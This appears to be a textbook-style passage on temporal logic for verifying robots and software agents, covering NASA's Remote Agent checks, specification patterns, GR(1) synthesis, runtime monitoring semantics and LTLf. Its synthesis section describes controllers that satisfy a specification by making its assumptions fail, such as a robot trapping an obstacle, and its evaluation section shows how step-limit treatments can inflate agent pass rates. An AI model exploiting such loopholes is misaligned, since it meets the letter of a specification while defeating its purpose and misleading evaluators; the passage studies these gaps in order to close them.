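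Knowledge in this sense consists of whatever follows from the observations and the model of the system, whether or not the neural network uses it. If a green light is in view of the robot's camera and only staff can switch it on, the robot "knows" it has permission, even if its policy ignores that part of the image. The definition also assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that every past observation counts. This does not suit a language-model agent that can no longer read its earliest messages. For such an agent, one would compare runs only by what it can still read.

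Checking knowledge requirements under perfect recall takes a lot of computation. The general bounds grow by one exponential, in the size of the system, for each level of nesting, as in "the operator knows that the robot knows". In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio proved much better bounds for two classes of formula. Positive specifications, which require knowledge but never ignorance, take polynomial time in the size of the system, however deep the nesting. The ward requirement is positive and can be checked with two copies of the system, by verifying that whenever two runs have looked the same so far and the robot is about to enter in one, it has permission in the other. For negative specifications, such as G ¬K diagnosis ("the robot never learns the diagnosis"), the bound is exponential in the size of the system, because the checker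 has to establish that for every run, another run looks the same and has a different diagnosis.

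## Specifying spacecraft and robots, 1997 to 2019

In 1997, NASA engineers checked the Remote Agent, a program that later controlled a spacecraft, against two requirements, one of them written as an LTL formula of the same form as G(call → F deliver). They found five errors without needing any of the richer logics.

### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was a program that controlled a spacecraft according to goals, instead of the detailed command sequences that earlier spacecraft had followed. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory built it and tested it on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998. One component turned mission goals into plans, a second, the Executive, carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two attempts to find errors in the Executive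 with a model checker.

The Executive ran many tasks at once, which could conflict. For example, one task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off. A task therefore had to lock a condition in a table before bringing it about. If a locked condition failed anyway, a background process called the daemon was supposed to detect that the table no longer matched the record of the spacecraft's actual state and interrupt the tasks that relied on the condition.

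In April and May 1997, the team modeled this part of the Executive for SPIN, a model checker that accepts LTL. They reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model and allowed only a few tasks and conditions, to keep the number of states small. They then checked two properties.

- The release property: a task releases all its locks before it terminates.
- The abort property: if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually terminates.

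The release property became an assertion at the end of each task, which SPIN checks whenever a run reaches it. The abort property became the formula G(broken → F informed). SPIN found one error that violated the release property and three that violated the abort property. A fifth error only made some code run twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the errors.

1. The daemon compares the table with the record and finds that they match.
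2. It looks at a counter that goes up with every change on board. The counter has not moved since the last round, so the daemon decides to sleep until the next change.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition breaks. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet waiting for one.
4. The daemon falls asleep. Unless something else changes, it never checks the table again, and the affected tasks carry on.

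The team suggested putting the test and the wait into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

Modeling took about twelve person-weeks and verification about one week. Each SPIN search took at most twenty seconds. The engineers did not prove that the model preserved the errors of the LISP program, so the model may have hidden some, but every error they found in the model was also in the program. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) also described the work in a journal article, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*.

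The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on May 17, 1999. By the next morning, it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but then it failed to carry out an expected command. Two threads of the Executive had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same mistake as in 1997, in another part of the code. The code tested a condition and then waited, with no critical section around the two steps. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The flight team found the mistake the same afternoon and completed the remaining objectives that Friday. They also wrote a patch, but the mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had had little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur.

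The verification group at Ames then spent a weekend testing whether their methods could have caught the error, without contacting the flight team. Some of them read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others rewrote the core of these lines as a small Java program, translated it for SPIN with their own tool, Java PathFinder, and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. They needed no temporal formula, because SPIN checks for deadlocks by default. The test was not completely blind, since members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997, which greatly helped narrow the search.

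The first check had missed the error for two reasons. Its purpose was to evaluate model checking, so it covered only part of the Executive, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Both checks concerned how tasks shared resources, and neither examined the Remote Agent's planner or the quality of its plans.

### The formulas people write

Specifiers often have trouble writing even simple requirements in LTL. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of an elevator that may pass a waiting caller at most twice before it opens its doors at the caller's floor. The LTL formula has five nested U's. Dwyer and colleagues thought that most specifiers needed only a small part of the logic, so they proposed a catalog of templates. Each template combines a *pattern*, such as absence ("p never happens"),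 with a *scope*, the part of the run where the pattern applies. The scope can be the whole run, or the part before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another. For example, the rule that the robot needs a new permission for each visit to the ward combines the absence of entry with the scope "after leaving the ward until permission".

To test their idea, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. Of these, 511 (92%) fit a pattern. The most common pattern was response ("p is always followed by q"), with 245 cases, followed by universality ("p always holds") with 119 and absence ("p never holds") with 85. About 80% of the specifications applied to the whole run. Most of the sample therefore belonged to the two kinds of requirement that Pnueli had singled out in 1977, eventualities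 and invariances.

The sample had two biases. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, although the same three patterns were also the most common among the other 251. A survey of formal specifications also cannot include requirements that nobody managed to formalize, so the 92% does not measure the share of engineers' requirements that fit a pattern. Dwyer and colleagues also found about ten specifications that were plainly wrong, because the formula did not match its description or made no sense.

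Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) made a similar catalog for mobile robots in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. They extracted 245 requirements from 306 robotics papers and identified 22 patterns for movement, avoidance and reactions to events. The table gives four patterns from the two catalogs as formulas for the delivery robot, where *east* and *west* stand for the two wings of the hospital.

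| Pattern | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Every call is eventually followed by a delivery. | G(call → F deliver) |
| Precedence | The robot enters the ward only after it has permission. | F ward → (¬ward U (permit ∧ ¬ward)) |
| Ordered visit | The robot visits the east wing and later the west wing, and does not enter the west wing first. | F(east ∧ F west) ∧ (¬west U east) |
| Patrolling | The robot keeps visiting both wings. | GF east ∧ GF west |

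Users of templates still need to read the formulas. The precedence formula is stricter than ¬ward W permit because it forbids the robot to enter the ward in the same step that staff give permission. The nearest pattern in the robot catalog, past avoidance, has the template ¬ward U permit, which requires staff to give permission eventually.

It is also easy to forget the second half of the ordered-visit formula, which forbids visiting the second location before the first. Menghi and colleagues suppose that the instruction "visit the kitchen and the office" means "in that order". An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies that formula.

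One of the catalog's own templates has a similar problem. For "keep visiting these places in sequence", it gives GF(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)). This is equivalent to plain patrolling, GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c, because if all three places are visited infinitely often, every visit to a is followed at some point by a visit to b, and that one by a visit to c. A robot that endlessly repeats the order c, b, a therefore satisfies the formula. Enforcing the order requires one of the catalog's stricter patterns.

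Menghi and colleagues tested the catalog on 436 English requirements from two robot-programming tools, Spectra and LTLMoP. Two of the researchers read each requirement independently. They could not express 66 with the patterns, and at least one reader found another 102 ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of these, about a quarter of all the requirements. Some of their different choices for the other 156 may be equivalent, like the two kinds of patrolling, so 156 is an upper limit on the real disagreements.

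The catalog did better on specifications that were already formal, covering 1,154 of 1,251, again 92%. The figure is high partly because Menghi and colleagues extended the catalog to fit some of these specifications. Of the 1,216 formulas from Spectra, 424 matched at first, and another 442 matched only variants added after the formulas had been examined. About two thirds of the Spectra formulas require an immediate reaction, either in the same step, G(p → q), or in the next, G(p → X q). These requirements are safety properties, and they are easy to write in the restricted kind of formula from which Spectra builds controllers.

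### Synthesis as a game

In reactive synthesis, the engineer divides the formula's atomic propositions into those the robot controls, such as dock and deliver, and those its environment controls, such as call and permit. The algorithm treats the robot and its environment as opponents in an endless game. In each round, the environment sets the values of its propositions, and then the robot sets its own. The robot wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula.

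A *strategy* for the robot is a rule that determines each move from everything the environment has done so far. A strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does is a correct controller. If no such strategy exists, the formula is *unrealizable*, and the algorithm returns a proof of this, as Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman note in a review of synthesis for robots.

If the robot needs a lift, for example, G(call → F deliver) is unrealizable, because the environment can call once and then never provide the lift. Adding the fairness assumption that the lift is available infinitely often gives GF lift → G(call → F deliver).

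Synthesis takes much more computation than model checking. The robot has to choose each move without knowing what the environment will do next, so synthesis needs a deterministic automaton. Making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential to the one from the translation. In 1989, Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that no algorithm can avoid a worst-case time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a doubly exponential function, is about four billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Aminof and colleagues blame the deterministic automata for holding back the use of synthesis in applications. This is one reason for the later interest in formulas over finite traces, whose automata are easier to make deterministic.

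In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar avoided the problem by restricting the formulas. Their fragment, *generalized reactivity(1)* or GR(1), consists of implications from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the system. Each side is a conjunction of parts of three kinds:

- conditions on position 0, without temporal operators;
- safety conditions G B, where B refers only to the current position and the next;
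- liveness conditions GF B, where B refers to a single position.

The safety conditions become the rules of the game, which determine the moves each player may make. Winning then depends only on the liveness conditions:

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₖ).

Many requirements fit this form once the designer adds a variable. To express G(call → F deliver), the designer adds a proposition *pending*, which becomes true at a call and false at a delivery, and requires GF ¬pending. Persistence requirements such as FG ¬ward still cannot be expressed as guarantees in this form.

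For a game with n states, the algorithm takes time proportional to n³. The states are truth assignments to the propositions, so each new proposition can double n. The total time is therefore still exponential in the number of propositions, but no longer doubly exponential.

### Robots that search and herd

In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) used GR(1) to generate controllers for mobile robots. They divided the floor plan into polygons and used one proposition for each. Existing motion controllers can drive the robot from any point in one polygon into a neighboring one without crossing a third, so every step of the abstract game corresponds to a movement the robot can make.

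In their main example, a robot searches four of twelve regions for Nemo. If it finds him, it must stay there and film him, and if he disappears, it must switch off the camera and resume the search. The environment controls one proposition, *nemo*, which is true when the robot's sensor detects him. The goal for region 5, for example, is GF(region5 ∨ nemo), which means that the robot keeps visiting the region unless it keeps seeing Nemo. The only substantial assumption is that the sensor reading cannot change outside the four regions.

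A larger example shows the advantage of an algorithm that can report failure. A robot has to herd dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points in a building with 35 regions, under ten further rules. In an earlier version of the rules, one required the robot to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade it to herd a dog and a cat together. The algorithm produced no controller, because a robot that sees a dog and a cat at the same time must break one of the three rules. The engineers then added an exception for dogs to the rule about cats.

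The resulting controllers are correct only if the assumptions hold. If the robot detects Nemo in a region where the assumptions rule him out, its automaton has no next state and the program stops with an error. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also assume perfect sensors. If the vision system mistakes an orange cushion in region 5 for Nemo, the robot stops and films the cushion. The formula is still true because *nemo* stands for the sensor reading.

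### Satisfying a formula by breaking its assumption

A GR(1) formula is an implication with the assumptions on its left side, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mentioned this in passing, and Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) showed in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* that standard synthesis produces such controllers. In their first example, a robot keeps a door shut by standing next to it, and the delivery robot could do the same.

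Suppose that the robot has to visit the ward again and again, GF ward. The ward door opens outwards into the corridor. The robot can wait at the far end of the corridor and, when the door is open, drive into the ward and later come back. It can also park against the door, and then the door cannot open. The engineer makes two assumptions about the environment: GF open (the door opens again and again) and G(parked → X ¬open) (if the robot is parked against the door, the door is closed at the next step). The specification is

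(GF open ∧ G(parked → X ¬open)) → GF ward.

Two controllers satisfy it. The truth values below are for a hospital where staff open the door as often as they can.

| Controller | GF open | GF ward | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the far end, enters when the door opens, comes back, and repeats | true | true | true |
| Parks against the door and stays there forever | false | false | true |

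The formula does not favor the first controller. GR(1) synthesis uses a slightly stronger connective, *strict implication*, under which the system may not break a safety rule before the environment breaks one of its own. This does not help, because the parked robot breaks no safety rule.

The algorithm can even favor the second kind of controller. It works backwards from the robot's goal and collects positions from which the robot can win. These include positions where the robot may wait as long as some assumed event has not occurred, and the algorithm does not distinguish waiting for the door to open from keeping it shut. Positions where the environment has no legal move left also count as won. The algorithm finds these positions early, so the controller may head for them even when there is a route to the goal.

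Ehlers and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-8 grid, where a robot patrolled between two cells alongside a moving obstacle, which could be a person. They assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if the two stayed next to each other for a long time. The robot sometimes drove to the obstacle and trapped it in a corner instead of going to its goal, unless the goal was already very close. The obstacle could then never move away, so the assumption was false and the robot had no further obligations.

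One repair is to weaken the assumption so that the robot cannot make it false. If GF(open ∨ parked) replaces GF open, a robot that parks forever satisfies the assumption but never visits the ward, so it violates the specification. The patient controller still works, because it never parks against the door. Ehlers and colleagues accept that such changes work but object that a specification may need many exceptions, and that the cases needing them are hard to find. Removing the assumption altogether would make the requirement unrealizable, because staff could then keep the door shut forever.

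They changed the algorithm instead. A *cooperative* controller satisfies the specification, and every finite prefix of its runs also has some continuation, under the same controller, in which all the assumptions hold. The parked robot fails this test because the door never opens in any continuation of its run. The extra condition is a branching-time requirement on the finished controller. For the ward door it amounts to AG E GF open, which no LTL formula can express, for the same reason as AG EF dock, so adding another conjunct to the LTL specification cannot produce the same effect.

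The new algorithm first removes the robot's moves into positions where the environment has no legal move. It then keeps a waiting position only if some path leads from it towards the robot's goal, and a winning position only if, for each assumed event, some path leads to that event without leaving the winning positions. The running time is still singly exponential in the number of propositions, but it can be considerably longer in practice. On the small grid, synthesis took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8. In a maze of 32 by 32 cells, with about two million game positions, it took 464 seconds instead of 28.

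Cooperation is a weak requirement, because the environment only has to remain able to meet its assumptions. A controller that parks the robot against the door for an hour before each visit still counts as cooperative, since the door can open afterwards. In some games the robot cannot prevent the environment from getting stuck, so no cooperative controller exists. For these cases, Ehlers and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary controller and switching to a cooperative one if the run reaches a position from which one exists. The loophole comes from the implication, so a learned controller can exploit it just as a synthesized one can.

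## Judging runs that were cut off, 2003 to 2011

Synthesis and model checking cover every infinite run of a model. When nobody has a reliable model, engineers use tests and monitors, which record only the steps the system has taken so far. Suppose the delivery robot receives a call and the test stops at that moment. LTL is defined only on infinite traces, so G(call → F deliver) has no truth value on this run. Manna and Pnueli's method of repeating the last state forever would make the formula false, although the robot had no time to deliver anything.

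The right verdict depends on why the run stopped. A *completed run* has no further steps, for example because the robot finished its shift and switched itself off, so an unanswered call will stay unanswered. A *truncated run* could have continued, but something outside the system, such as the end of a test, cut it off. The recorded steps can be identical in both cases.

### The weak, neutral and strong views

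Chip designers faced this problem when they simulated circuits for a limited number of steps. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) describes two engineers who might want different things. One wants the test to continue until the circuit has met every obligation. The other monitors someone else's test in the background and does not want to blame the circuit for an obligation that is open only because the test was short.

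The second engineer could replace U with W in the specification. Eisner and colleagues did not want people to rewrite a formula just to run a simulation, so they kept the formulas and defined three ways to evaluate them.

- In the *weak view*, a formula is true if nothing has gone wrong with it yet. Doubtful cases count as true.
- In the *strong view*, a formula is true only if the run already contains everything needed to establish it. Doubtful cases count as false.
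- In the *neutral view*, a formula is evaluated as if the run were completed. This is the older semantics for finite traces, which later became known as LTLf.

The exact definitions differ in how they treat positions past the end of the run. Every formula is true there in the weak view and false there in the strong view, while in the neutral view these positions do not exist. The operators work as in LTL, except that negation switches between the weak and strong views: ¬φ is weakly true if φ is not strongly true, and strongly true if φ is not weakly true. The switch is needed because φ and ¬φ are both weakly true past the end, which ordinary negation would not allow.

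The table shows what follows for a finite run. In each column, "true" means true in that view.

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| F φ | always true | φ is true at some position of the run | φ is true at some position of the run |
| G φ | φ is true at every position of the run | φ is true at every position of the run | always false |
| φ U ψ | φ is true until ψ is, or until the run stops | φ is true until ψ is, within the run | φ is true until ψ is, within the run |
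| X φ, at the last position | true | false | false |

A formula that is strongly true of a run is also neutrally true, and one that is neutrally true is also weakly true. On infinite traces, the three views agree. On a finite run, the weak and strong views can conflict with ordinary logic. For example, if the robot has made no delivery so far, F deliver and its negation G ¬deliver are both weakly true, and neither is strongly true.

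### Three and four truth values

With only two truth values, a monitor has to guess in doubtful cases. In *Monitoring of real-time properties*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a third value in 2006. Their logic, LTL₃, has the same formulas as LTL. The verdict on a finite run is

- *true* if every infinite continuation of the run satisfies the formula;
- *false* if no infinite continuation satisfies it;
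- *inconclusive* otherwise.

The verdict is therefore "true" for good prefixes, "false" for bad prefixes, and "inconclusive" for all other runs.

If a formula is strongly true on a finite run, it is true in LTL₃, and if it is not weakly true, it is false in LTL₃. The converses fail because the weak and strong views depend on how the formula is written. For example, G(¬ward ∨ F false) is equivalent to G ¬ward, since F false can never be satisfied. Once the robot enters the ward, both formulas are false in LTL₃. But F false is weakly true on every finite run, so G(¬ward ∨ F false) stays weakly true whatever the robot does.

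Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart found a single inconclusive verdict too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish a robot with an open call from one without. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), they kept the final verdicts of LTL₃ and used the neutral view to split the inconclusive verdict into *presumably true*, when the formula is neutrally true, and *presumably false*, when it is not. They called the result RV-LTL, for runtime verification.

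Consider a short run in which the robot answers one call and then receives another, after which the test stops.

| Position | True propositions |
|---|---|
| 0 | dock |
| 1 | dock, call |
| 2 | deliver |
| 3 | call |

The verdicts on three requirements are as follows.

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong | LTL₃ | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬ward | true | true | false | inconclusive | presumably true |
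| F dock | true | true | true | true | true |
| G(call → F deliver) | true | false | false | inconclusive | presumably false |

The robot is outside the ward at all four positions, so G ¬ward is true in the weak and neutral views. It is false in the strong view because it would also have to hold past the end, where every formula is false. In LTL₃, the verdict is inconclusive because the robot might enter the ward at position 4 or stay out forever. In RV-LTL, the verdict is presumably true because the formula is true in the neutral view.

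**F dock** is true in all three views because the robot is at its dock at position 0. No continuation can change this, so the verdicts in LTL₃ and RV-LTL are final.

**G(call → F deliver).** In the weak view, the formula is true, because a delivery may come after the end of the run. In the neutral view, the implication is true at positions 0 and 2, where there is no call, and at position 1, because a delivery follows at position 2. It is false at position 3, so the formula is false. In the strong view, no formula that starts with G is true of a finite run. In LTL₃, the verdict is inconclusive, because a delivery at position 4 with no further calls would satisfy the formula and endless inactivity would violate it. RV-LTL follows the neutral view and gives the verdict presumably false.

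If the test had stopped one step earlier, the last verdict would have been "presumably true". For this formula, RV-LTL only indicates whether a call is pending.

Bauer and colleagues defended their combination with four demands on any logic for monitoring:

1. X φ is true only if there is a next position and φ is true there, unless φ is true of every trace.
2. A formula and its negation get different, opposite verdicts.
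3. No verdict is final while some continuation could still overturn it.
4. A verdict is final as soon as no continuation can overturn it.

The neutral view meets the first two requirements, but it gives final verdicts too early, as does any logic with only two truth values. LTL₃ fails only the second requirement, since a formula and its negation can both be inconclusive on the same run. RV-LTL meets all four.

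### Building the monitor

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives a procedure for turning any LTL formula into a monitor that outputs LTL₃ verdicts.

1. Build one Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some continuation.
3. As the run arrives, keep track of the states that each automaton could be in.
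4. If none of the current states for φ is marked, the verdict is "false". If none of the current states for ¬φ is marked, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

Their example is from C++ programming. A program must not start a new thread before it has finished setting up its shared resources, a requirement written ¬spawn U init. The monitor needs three states, one for each verdict. It raises an alarm as soon as a thread starts too early, and it can stop once setup is complete.

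In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tested how large monitors get in practice, using the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had collected for their catalog of patterns. They found 97 usable LTL formulas. For 54 of them, the monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata together. For the other 43, the monitor had a single state and always returned "inconclusive".

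### Requirements that never get a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a finite prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it is a good or a bad prefix. After an ugly prefix, the monitor can stop, because it can never reach a final verdict. Following a definition that Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave in 2006, they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes.

G(call → F deliver) is not monitorable at any point in a run, because all its prefixes are ugly, meaning that no finite continuation can settle whether the formula holds.

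1. Let u be any finite prefix. The formula expresses a liveness property, so u is not a bad prefix.
2. If a call arrives at every step after u and the robot never delivers again, this continuation violates the formula. Therefore u is not a good prefix.
3. Since u was arbitrary, the same is true of every finite extension of u. So u is ugly.

Response was the most common pattern in Dwyer and colleagues' collection, which probably accounts for many of the 43 single-state monitors.

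Every safety property is monitorable. If all continuations of a finite prefix satisfy the property, the prefix is good. If some continuation violates it, the resulting run has a bad prefix, and following that run far enough gives a bad extension of the original prefix. The same argument, with "good" and "bad" exchanged, shows that guarantee properties are monitorable.

Every obligation property is also monitorable, because it combines safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or". Any prefix can be extended until the first component has a final verdict, then further until the second has one, and so on. Once every component has a verdict, so does the combination. The obligation F ward → F deliver is neither a safety nor a guarantee property, but a delivery makes it permanently true. Bauer and colleagues used another formula of this class to refute the common belief that monitoring suits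 only safety properties.

A property is monitorable if a final verdict always remains possible, but that verdict may never come. For example, a monitor for G ¬ward stays inconclusive forever if the robot never enters the ward. With a safety property like this one, we can still infer that an infinite run without an alarm satisfies the property. This inference fails for F ward → F deliver. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies this property, and a robot that enters the ward but never delivers violates it, but the monitor's verdict is "inconclusive" at every step for both.

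A monitorable formula can contain a part that no monitor can check. GF dock is not monitorable, but GF dock ∧ G ¬ward is, because every prefix can be extended by a step into the ward, which violates the conjunction. The monitor for the conjunction detects only visits to the ward. An engineer who merges requirements into one formula and finds it monitorable should therefore also check whether each requirement is monitorable on its own.

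### Later proposals

In LTL₃, the verdicts on a formula's parts do not always determine the verdict on the whole. Before the first step of a run, *dock*, *ward* and ¬*ward* are all inconclusive. *Dock* ∨ *ward* is also inconclusive, but *ward* ∨ ¬*ward* is true. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL₃, unlike LTL, cannot be defined step by step from a formula's parts.

In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) give each formula two sets of runs instead of a truth value. One set contains the runs that are enough to establish the formula, and the other contains those that are enough to refute it. A run establishes a disjunction if it establishes either part, or if every continuation of it eventually establishes one part or the other. The empty run therefore establishes ward ∨ ¬ward, since every first step either is in the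 ward or is not. They proved that these sets carry the same information as the sets of infinite traces in ordinary LTL, so they regard LTL₃ as a more detailed presentation of LTL, not a separate logic. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

They used their semantics to justify *formula progression*, a common monitoring technique that rewrites the formula after every step into the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. On the four-step run above, G(call → F deliver) stays the same after position 0. After the call at position 1, it becomes F deliver ∧ G(call → F deliver). The delivery at position 2 turns it back into the original formula, and the call at position 3 adds F deliver again. The remaining condition never reduces to "true" or "false", but it shows what the robot still has to do. Progression agrees with LTL₃ only if the program that simplifies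 the formulas recognizes every tautology and contradiction, which takes a lot of computation.

Amjad and colleagues are more critical of RV-LTL. Its presumptions come from the neutral view, which treats a truncated run as complete. In their example, a light keeps switching on and off and is required to be on infinitely often. The verdict depends only on whether the light is on at the last observed step. For the same reason, under RV-LTL, GF dock is presumably true exactly when the robot is at its dock at the end of the test.

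They add that the presumption is always "true" for an undecided safety property and always "false" for an undecided guarantee. This holds for safety formulas built with G and W, and for guarantees built with F and U, as long as negation appears only in front of propositions, but it does not hold for formulas with X. For example, X ¬ward is a safety property, but after one step it is presumably false, because the neutral view requires a next position.

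*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) bases the presumption on how the system behaved earlier in the run. In its main example, two runs both end with an unanswered request. In the first, that request has already waited longer than any earlier one. In the second, the system answered every earlier request after the same short delay, and the last request arrives just as the recording stops. Under RV-LTL, the response formula is presumably false in both runs. The counting semantics compares the open request's wait with the longest earlier wait, so the formula is presumably false in the first run and presumably true in the second.

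By this rule, G(call → F deliver) is presumably true of the four-step run, because the robot answered its first call after one step and could still answer the second as quickly. The rule assumes that the system will go on behaving as it has, so the formula can still be presumably true of a robot that breaks down just before the test stops. If the robot had no earlier calls, there is no past behavior to base a prediction on.

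### Step limits and pass rates

Tests of software agents usually limit the number of steps. A run is completed if the agent declares its task finished, and truncated if the agent reaches the limit first. A log that does not record which happened lacks information needed to judge the run.

Suppose a coding agent must test its program after every edit, written G(edit → F test), and testers give two such agents 100 tasks each, with a limit of 50 steps per task. They count the runs as follows.

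| How the run stopped | Last edit tested? | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ended it | yes | 48 | 29 |
| The agent ended it | no | 12 | 1 |
| The step limit cut it off | yes | 22 | 28 |
| The step limit cut it off | no | 18 | 42 |

The neutral view is right for runs that the agents ended themselves, since no test can follow. Agent A passes 48 of these and agent B passes 29. Each agent's overall pass rate depends on how the testers treat the truncated runs.

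| Treatment of truncated runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral view: treat them as completed | 70% | 57% |
| Weak view: count all of them as passes | 88% | 99% |
| Strong view: count all of them as failures | 48% | 29% |
| Leave them out | 80% | 97% |

For agent A, the neutral view gives 48 + 22 = 70 passes out of 100, the weak view gives 48 + 40 = 88, and leaving out the truncated runs gives 48 out of 60. On the same runs, agent A looks better in the neutral and strong views, and agent B looks better in the other two rows.

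None of the four treatments is right in general. The strong view is useless here because it fails even an agent that has tested every edit. The weak view passes an agent that makes an edit and then wastes the rest of its steps. Leaving out the truncated runs favors an agent that finishes only its easy tasks. Under the neutral view, the verdict depends on the exact step limit. An agent that alternates between editing and testing, starting with an edit, passes with a limit of 50 steps and fails with a limit of 51.

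Testers can avoid a misleading total by reporting the four groups separately, much as RV-LTL separates final from presumed verdicts. They can also reduce doubtful cases, for example by giving the agent no new work at the limit but allowing it a few more steps to finish what is pending, or by replacing F test with a deadline, which makes the requirement a safety property.

The choice of view matters less for prohibitions. For a rule such as "the agent never deletes a backup", G ¬delete, the weak and neutral views agree on every run. An agent that breaks the rule fails under every view, whether or not it reaches the limit.

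Runs can also stop because a person intervenes. Eisner and colleagues added an operator for a similar case in hardware, where a reset cancels whatever a circuit was about to do. The formula φ trunc_w b is true if φ is true, or if b becomes true at some position and φ is weakly true of the part of the run before that position. Let *stop* be true when someone presses the agent's stop button. Under (G(edit → F test)) trunc_w *stop*, an agent need not have tested its last edit if someone stops it first. A deletion before the button press still violates (G ¬delete) trunc_w *stop*.

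## A logic for runs that end, 2013 to 2026

In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi turned the neutral view, which treats every finite run as completed, into a logic for artificial intelligence called LTLf, or LTL on finite traces. Aminof and colleagues explain that it suited the field because planning tasks end. A planning system receives a goal, works out a plan, carries it out and then waits for the next goal.

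### Strong next and weak next

LTLf uses the syntax of LTL and evaluates F, G and U as the neutral view does. On a nonempty trace with positions 0 to n, position n has no successor, so LTLf has two versions of "next":

- X φ, the *strong next*, is true at position i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- N φ, the *weak next*, is true at position i if i = n or φ is true at i + 1.

In LTL, ¬X φ is equivalent to X ¬φ. In LTLf, it is equivalent to N ¬φ instead, because X φ is false at the last position, whatever φ is. The formula N false is true only at the last position and is abbreviated *last*. Some papers write X for the weak operator and X[!] for the strong one.

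Over finite traces, LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic and star-free regular expressions. Like LTL, it therefore cannot require the number of scans in a run to be even. De Giacomo and Vardi's second logic, LDLf, adds the regular expressions of linear dynamic logic and can express every regular property, including this one. The automata methods described below also work for LDLf.

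### Familiar formulas with new meanings

Many LTL formulas change their meaning when the trace is finite.

| Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace |
|---|---|---|
| GF dock | The robot visits its dock infinitely often. | The robot is at its dock in the last state. |
| FG dock | From some point on, the robot stays at its dock. | The robot is at its dock in the last state. |
| G(call → X reply) | A reply comes one step after every call. | The same, and no call comes in the last state. |
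| G X p | p is true at every position after the first. | false on every trace |
| F N p | p is true at some later position. | true on every trace |

The first two rows follow from the definitions.

1. If GF p is true, then F p is true at every position, including n. No position comes after n, so p is true at n.
2. Conversely, if p is true at n, then every position has a p at or after it, so GF p is true.
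3. If FG p is true, then p is true at every position from some j to n, which includes n. Conversely, if p is true at n, choosing j = n makes FG p true.

Formulas carried over from LTL can become contradictory. On a finite trace, the patrolling pattern GF east ∧ GF west requires the robot to be in both wings at once in the last state.

G(call → X reply) fails whenever a call comes in the last state, since X reply is false there. The weak version, G(call → N reply), does not require a reply to that call. Which to use depends on who decides when the run ends. If the robot can switch itself off, the strong version, with X, forbids it from doing so just after a call. If its shift ends at a fixed time, the weak version is fairer. Weinhuber and colleagues give two examples of choosing the wrong "next": G X p is false on every trace because X p is false in the last state, and F N p is true on every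 trace because N p is always true there.

Some formulas with X need no repair, such as the rule that the robot needs a new permission for each visit, G((ward ∧ X ¬ward) → X(¬ward W permit)). Its left side is true only where there is a next position, so the X on the right never refers to a position after the end of the run.

### Formulas that survive padding

Before LTLf had its own tools, people often padded a finite run with endless dummy steps, in which a new proposition *end* is true and all others are false, so that they could use ordinary LTL tools. In 2014, De Giacomo, Riccardo De Masellis and Marco Montali showed that this method is not correct in general. They called a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if, for every finite trace, it has the same truth value in LTLf as it has in LTL on the padded trace.

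G(call → F deliver) is insensitive, because the padding adds no new calls and no deliveries that could answer earlier ones. GF dock is sensitive. It is true in LTLf if the robot finishes at its dock, but false on every padded trace, because *dock* is never true in the padding. G(call → X reply) is insensitive, since a call in the last state makes it false either way. G(call → X ¬ward) is sensitive. A call in the last state makes it false in LTLf, because there is no next state, but not on the padded trace, where the robot is outside the ward in the next state.

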